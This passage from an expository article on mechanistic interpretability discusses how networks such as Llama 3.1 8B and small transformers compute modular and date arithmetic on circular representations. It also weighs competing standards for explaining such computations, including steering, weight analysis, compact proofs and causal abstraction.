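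In the earlier experiments on dates, moving August to another point on the month circle changed the answer, but it could have done so by changing which number the model adds later. At the last token, a circle for the answer appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. The answer circle that Engels and colleagues found at layer 25 of Mistral 7B could likewise result from converting the sum into the answer.

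In the layer 18 MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the layer's addition. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers switched off either these neurons or all the others in that MLP. Date questions were limited to one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons left | Without the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
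| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

The neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. Each neuron adds a vector to the plane of its group's circle, and its activation sets the vector's length. For "four hours after 18:00", the vectors in the groups examined add up to points near the correct angles for 22, so neurons that look like heuristics individually are computing angles together. The two neurons with a period of 2 track whether the answer is odd or even, and switching them off shifts probability to the neighbouring answers.

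They also come closer to real multiplication than anything found in GPT-J, because each gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. If the readings were pure cosines and the gate's nonlinear function were exactly ReLU, the output would contain ½ cos wa cos wb, one of the products in the clock's formula. It would also contain other terms, which the other neurons in the group would have to cancel.

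For ordinary addition, both readings in all 28 neurons mix the two numbers. Multiplying two such mixtures also gives the required products, but Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the terms combine into the angle of the sum. They also did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February, the step where many of its mistakes seem to occur. When the model answered a month question wrongly, copying its intermediate result into an addition prompt produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

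## What an explanation of such a computation must contain

The study of addition in GPT-J identified the number helices that enter the middle MLPs and the helix that leaves them, but not how the neurons turn two helices into one. Whether that counts as an explanation depends on the standard we apply. Researchers who study computation on curves have used at least five:

| Standard | What an account must supply | What it can still leave open |
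|---|---|---|
| Shape | The curve that represents the quantity | Whether later layers use the curve |
| Function | A formula from the input curves to the output curve | Whether the network follows those steps |
| Intervention | Evidence that moving an activation along the curve changes the output as predicted | Which operation the network performs |
| Weights | How the learned weights carry out the formula | Whether the account is any simpler than the weights |
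| Compression | An account that makes the network cheaper to check | Whether a poor result reflects poor understanding or a weak proof method |

### Shape and function

The shape of a representation limits which computations can follow, but it doesn't determine which one the network uses. If a network stores a number as an angle on a circle and later layers represent the doubled angle, there must be a nonlinear step in between. But the same circles can be the input to either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, which are two different methods of modular addition. A network may also not use the circle for the task at all. Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle, but doesn't use that circle to add months.

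An explanation must also include how later layers can read the quantity, which the shape alone doesn't determine. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to match the distribution's mean and spread. Its activations for means from 300 to 700 lie along a curve. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction reads the mean along the whole curve. The directions that separate neighbouring means have their own geometry, which a plot of the activations doesn't show.

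A formula from input to output is more useful because it makes predictions for inputs that no one has tried. The pizza formula, for example, predicts weak scores for nearly opposite numbers. But several formulas may fit, as the clock and pizza formulas both do to a large extent, and some pairs of formulas are impossible to separate by fit. For any two numbers x and y,

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

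The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. With x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, for example, both sides equal 0.4. A network could therefore compute the products in the clock's formula either by multiplying coordinates directly or by squaring their sum and difference, subtracting, and dividing by four. The two methods would give the same output for every input, but their intermediate values would differ. Setting (x − y)² to zero inside the network would change the output only if the network used the second method, because the first never computes that quantity.

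*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and a simplified model can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without that agreement showing which part of the network represents each variable.

### Moving activations along the curve

Moving an activation along the curve tests more than deleting the curve does, because it tests a prediction at each point along the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran such tests in Llama 3.1 8B with questions whose answers are weekdays, months, letters or ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew another curve through the model's average output distributions. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in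 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the values in between, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs over the whole path. They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path through natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The last two columns show how closely a straight line and the activations found by this search match the original activation curve (R²).

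| Answers | Straying, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Match, straight line | Match, activations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The reverse experiment provides stronger evidence. A path along the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which would produce the answers Tuesday and Wednesday regardless of the shape connecting them. In the reverse experiment, the search could have found quite different activations, and it partly did when the task involved ages.

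We would also expect jumps if the curve bends through more than two dimensions. Suppose that the days of the week lay on a plain circle and that later layers scored each day by its dot product with the activation. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday would each score 0.20, while Monday and Thursday would each score 0.05, so the model would not skip any days. On the rippled five-dimensional curve used earlier to illustrate ringing, Monday and Thursday would each score 0.54 and the days between them 0.06, so the model would skip Tuesday and Wednesday.

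When Sarfati and colleagues moved an activation along a straight line, halfway from the point for a mean of 300 to the point for a mean of 700, the model's predictions centred on 500 as intended, but their spread became much too wide. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to its original value. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compared distances along the data with straight-line distances in several activation spaces. Their curved steering method consistently outperformed a linear one, particularly where the two distances differed strongly.

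These experiments show that later layers respond to position on the curve, but they reveal less about how the model computed that position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and does much of its date arithmetic in layer 18, so an intervention at layer 28 tests how the model reads out an answer it has already computed. To test the arithmetic, researchers would have to move the inputs along their curves before layer 18 and check whether the intermediate sum moves by the right amount.

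### Showing how the weights do it

Two networks with the same input and output curves can turn one into the other in different ways, so a stricter standard requires explaining the weights. Yip and colleagues apply this standard to Gromov (2023), which gave a formula for a network that does modular addition with squaring neurons and showed that the weights of trained networks roughly follow waves of a single frequency. They object that this doesn't establish that trained networks follow the formula, because a different algorithm could have weights with the same property. Establishing that would also require showing how the neurons' phases and sizes combine.

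Nonlinear layers make this standard hard to meet. If a network multiplies its input by ten matrices in a row, we can replace them with one matrix of the same size. If there is a ReLU between each matrix and the next, we can't do this in general, and all ten matrices may matter.

However, this standard alone is too easy to satisfy. A complete list of the weights and a record of the layer's output for every input would describe the computation perfectly without explaining it. Yip and colleagues call such a description a null interpretation. They also apply the term to the earlier practice of running the MLP on all pairs of numbers to confirm that it doubles angles.

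### Measuring understanding by the cost of a proof

To exclude such lists, we can ask how much computation an explanation saves. A layer that connects a 128-dimensional residual stream to 512 neurons has 65,536 weights. With a modulus of 59 there are 3,481 pairs of numbers, so running the layer on all of them takes about 228 million multiplications. A check that used each weight once and each pair once would take about 69,000 steps. It would work only if we knew something about the weights that held for every pair.

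Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some value, and they judge the explanation by how much computation the proof takes and how high an accuracy it guarantees. The proof must assume that anything the explanation leaves out has the worst possible effect.

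"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, but a proof of a network's accuracy doesn't have to check each one. A head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of small numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful of them would alone. If the network is right on 9, 3, 3, 7 and 9, 5, 5, 7, it must also be right on 9, 3, 5, 7. The proof therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other, which leaves on the order of 64³ cases, about 262,000. Proofs that need less computation also group together all numbers well below the largest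 and assume the worst case for that group, which reduces the cases to the order of 64².

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Small numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many free numbers we would still need to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure that the proof assumes. Better understanding can also improve the guarantee without lengthening the proof. The proof in the bottom row guarantees 70.2% by using the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary with one of their inputs. A proof of the same length that doesn't use this fact guarantees only 34.9%.

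*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts this method to score accounts for accuracy and simplicity together. It also notes that generally only an account of causes and mechanisms will produce a useful guarantee. Such a guarantee is an advantage over a good fit, which gives no information about the inputs where the fit is poor.

The main objection is that a weak guarantee doesn't always mean weak understanding. Gross and colleagues could approximate each of the matrices that produce the attention scores with little error. When they assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. In practice the errors mostly cancel, but there may be no short explanation of why. Yip and colleagues' bounds on angle doubling are loose for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues suggest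 replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, though the resulting bounds would no longer be certain to hold.

The method also needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but hard for most of what a language model does. It is best treated as a strong test for small networks and components. Passing it shows that an account has captured something real about the network, though a correct account may still fail.

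### Can a flexible enough map match any algorithm?

Most claims that a language model runs an algorithm rest on a comparison called causal abstraction. Researchers link each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network's activations. They then copy that part from one run into another and check whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm. For example, if a network is adding 10 and 3 on a clock dial and we copy in the activations linked to the sum from a run on 2 + 4, it should answer 6. The link between variables and activations is called an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable.

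Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be any reversible function, this test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
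- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order that the algorithm computes them.
- The network gets the task right.

The conditions suggest how such a map can make a network appear to use an algorithm that it doesn't use. Because every input has its own activation, the map can convert each activation into a coordinate that holds the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After the researchers change that coordinate, the map has to convert the result back into an activation. Every answer has at least one activation that leads to it, so the result can be converted into one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, and a network that had memorized all 144 sums on the dial could appear to compute them as a clock does.

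The second condition fails in some networks in this literature. In Yip and colleagues' constant-attention transformer, 10 + 3 and 3 + 10 produce identical activations at the final position, so no map could match those activations to an algorithm that stores which number came first. A map could still match them to many other algorithms.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a model reads a sentence about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, in which Kristi gives something away. The model has to name Juana as the recipient. With a flexible map, they matched a simple algorithm for this task almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the problem also occurs outside the conditions of the proof.

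One reply is to allow only linear maps. Later layers read the residual stream through linear maps, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats linear decodability as a decent heuristic for what a later part of a system can easily read. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-410M, linear maps became more successful roughly as the model improved at the task, while the most flexible maps succeeded throughout training.

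Sutter and colleagues cite the weekday circles and the number helix as evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes the weekday circles as linear features with several dimensions. The difference is partly one of wording, because a rotation is enough to find the plane of a circle, and only the last step, from a point in the plane to an angle, is nonlinear. That step is the same for every circle and has no parameters to learn, so a map for a circle can be nonlinear without being flexible enough to hide an algorithm.

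Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even rotations can fit spurious features, and that a map can use a neuron that plays no causal role in the model.

Another reply is to test the map on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their map on separate sets of names, it failed on the new names, as we would expect if it had learned a lookup table. They agree that generalization should matter a lot, but they offer no rule for trading a map's accuracy against its complexity. Fitting the same map to an untrained network is also useful, because if it does equally well there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what training produced.

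The objection applies least to the small networks that add. Researchers can compute these networks' frequencies and phases with a Fourier transform of the weights, without training a map, and a proof about the weights rules out the possibility that a map, rather than the network, does the computation. The objection is more serious for language models, where researchers usually fit the subspace that they then intervene on.

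### Many features or one curve

The same computation can have two correct descriptions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues first found ten features that represent the character count, in a sparse dictionary of ten million features. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and about two are active at a time. Together they reconstruct the count curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature. A researcher can therefore describe the count by listing which features are active and how strongly, or by giving a position on the curve.

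Gurnee and colleagues argue that the list of features carries a "complexity tax". If ten features also represented the line width, a description of how a boundary head compares the two would have to cover up to 100 pairs of features. In terms of curves, the head rotates one onto the other with an offset of a few characters. The simpler description also led to a correct prediction. After finding one boundary head, whose output lay almost along a line, Gurnee and colleagues inferred that other heads must supply the curvature, and then found them.

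The researchers could find the curve only because they knew what to measure. They first tried probes and patching and made little progress. They didn't know that the model keeps line width separate from character count, or that it stores the width only at line breaks, and their first probes looked for a mixture of quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned which variables existed from the features, which a dictionary finds without anyone specifying the variables in advance. For the steps that involve the meaning of the next word, they had no parameters to plot and used features alone. The steering experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues also benefit from parameters known in advance, such as the order of the weekdays.

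A curve can also leave out variables that affect the representation. Gurnee and colleagues drew their curve by averaging activations over all texts with the same count, which removes any dependence on line width. The dictionary contained three features for counts of about 20 to 45. One responds at all widths, one responds more strongly in long lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of the line. So the representation of the count depends partly on the width, and a curve with one parameter can't show that.

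The list of features is apparently not arbitrary, because dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges. But this doesn't make the features a better account of the boundary heads, whose weights act on the whole curve. Gurnee and colleagues ended up with what is probably the most reliable procedure. They used features to find the variables, described the operation with a curve where the variable was known, and then went back to the features to look for anything the averages had removed.

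### When do two networks run the same algorithm?

A network's weights differ after every training run, so anyone who claims that two networks run the same algorithm has to ignore some differences. McCracken and colleagues observe that researchers who expect networks to develop "similar" mechanisms have rarely said whether they mean similar features, neuron roles, circuits or whole-network strategies.

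The best argument for treating clocks and pizzas as one algorithm is that the shared description covers both transformers and networks without attention, and correctly predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. If every low-level difference counted, two clocks with different frequencies would run different algorithms, and no finding about one network would carry over to another.

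A description can also be so general that nearly everything satisfies it. Merge sort and bubble sort both put a list in order by comparing items, but they are different algorithms because their steps differ and bubble sort becomes far slower on long lists. Clocks and pizzas differ similarly. Copying the intermediate point for 12 + 1 into a run on 10 + 3 would change nothing in an exact clock, but it would raise the right answer's score in a pizza. The two also fail on different inputs.

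McCracken and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They place their shared account at the first level, although they call it a universal abstract algorithm. In Marr's terms, the procedures can still differ, so part of the dispute is about the word "algorithm".

Whether clocks and pizzas perform the same computation depends on which variables we compare. They match if the only variables are the angles of the two numbers and of their sum, but not if we also include the intermediate point's distance from the centre. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise compares networks through simplified causal models, and notes that more than one map can link a network to the same model. Anyone claiming that two networks perform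 the same computation should therefore state which variables and maps they allow.

Proofs can test such claims at different levels of detail. Gross and colleagues worked out their explanation on one network and applied the resulting proofs to all 151. The guarantee from the three-number proof had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across the networks, so they share a mechanism at the level of detail that this proof uses. For modular addition, researchers could apply the bound on angle doubling that Yip and colleagues derived for constant attention to networks with ordinary attention. If it held about as well there, the case for two separate procedures would be much weaker.
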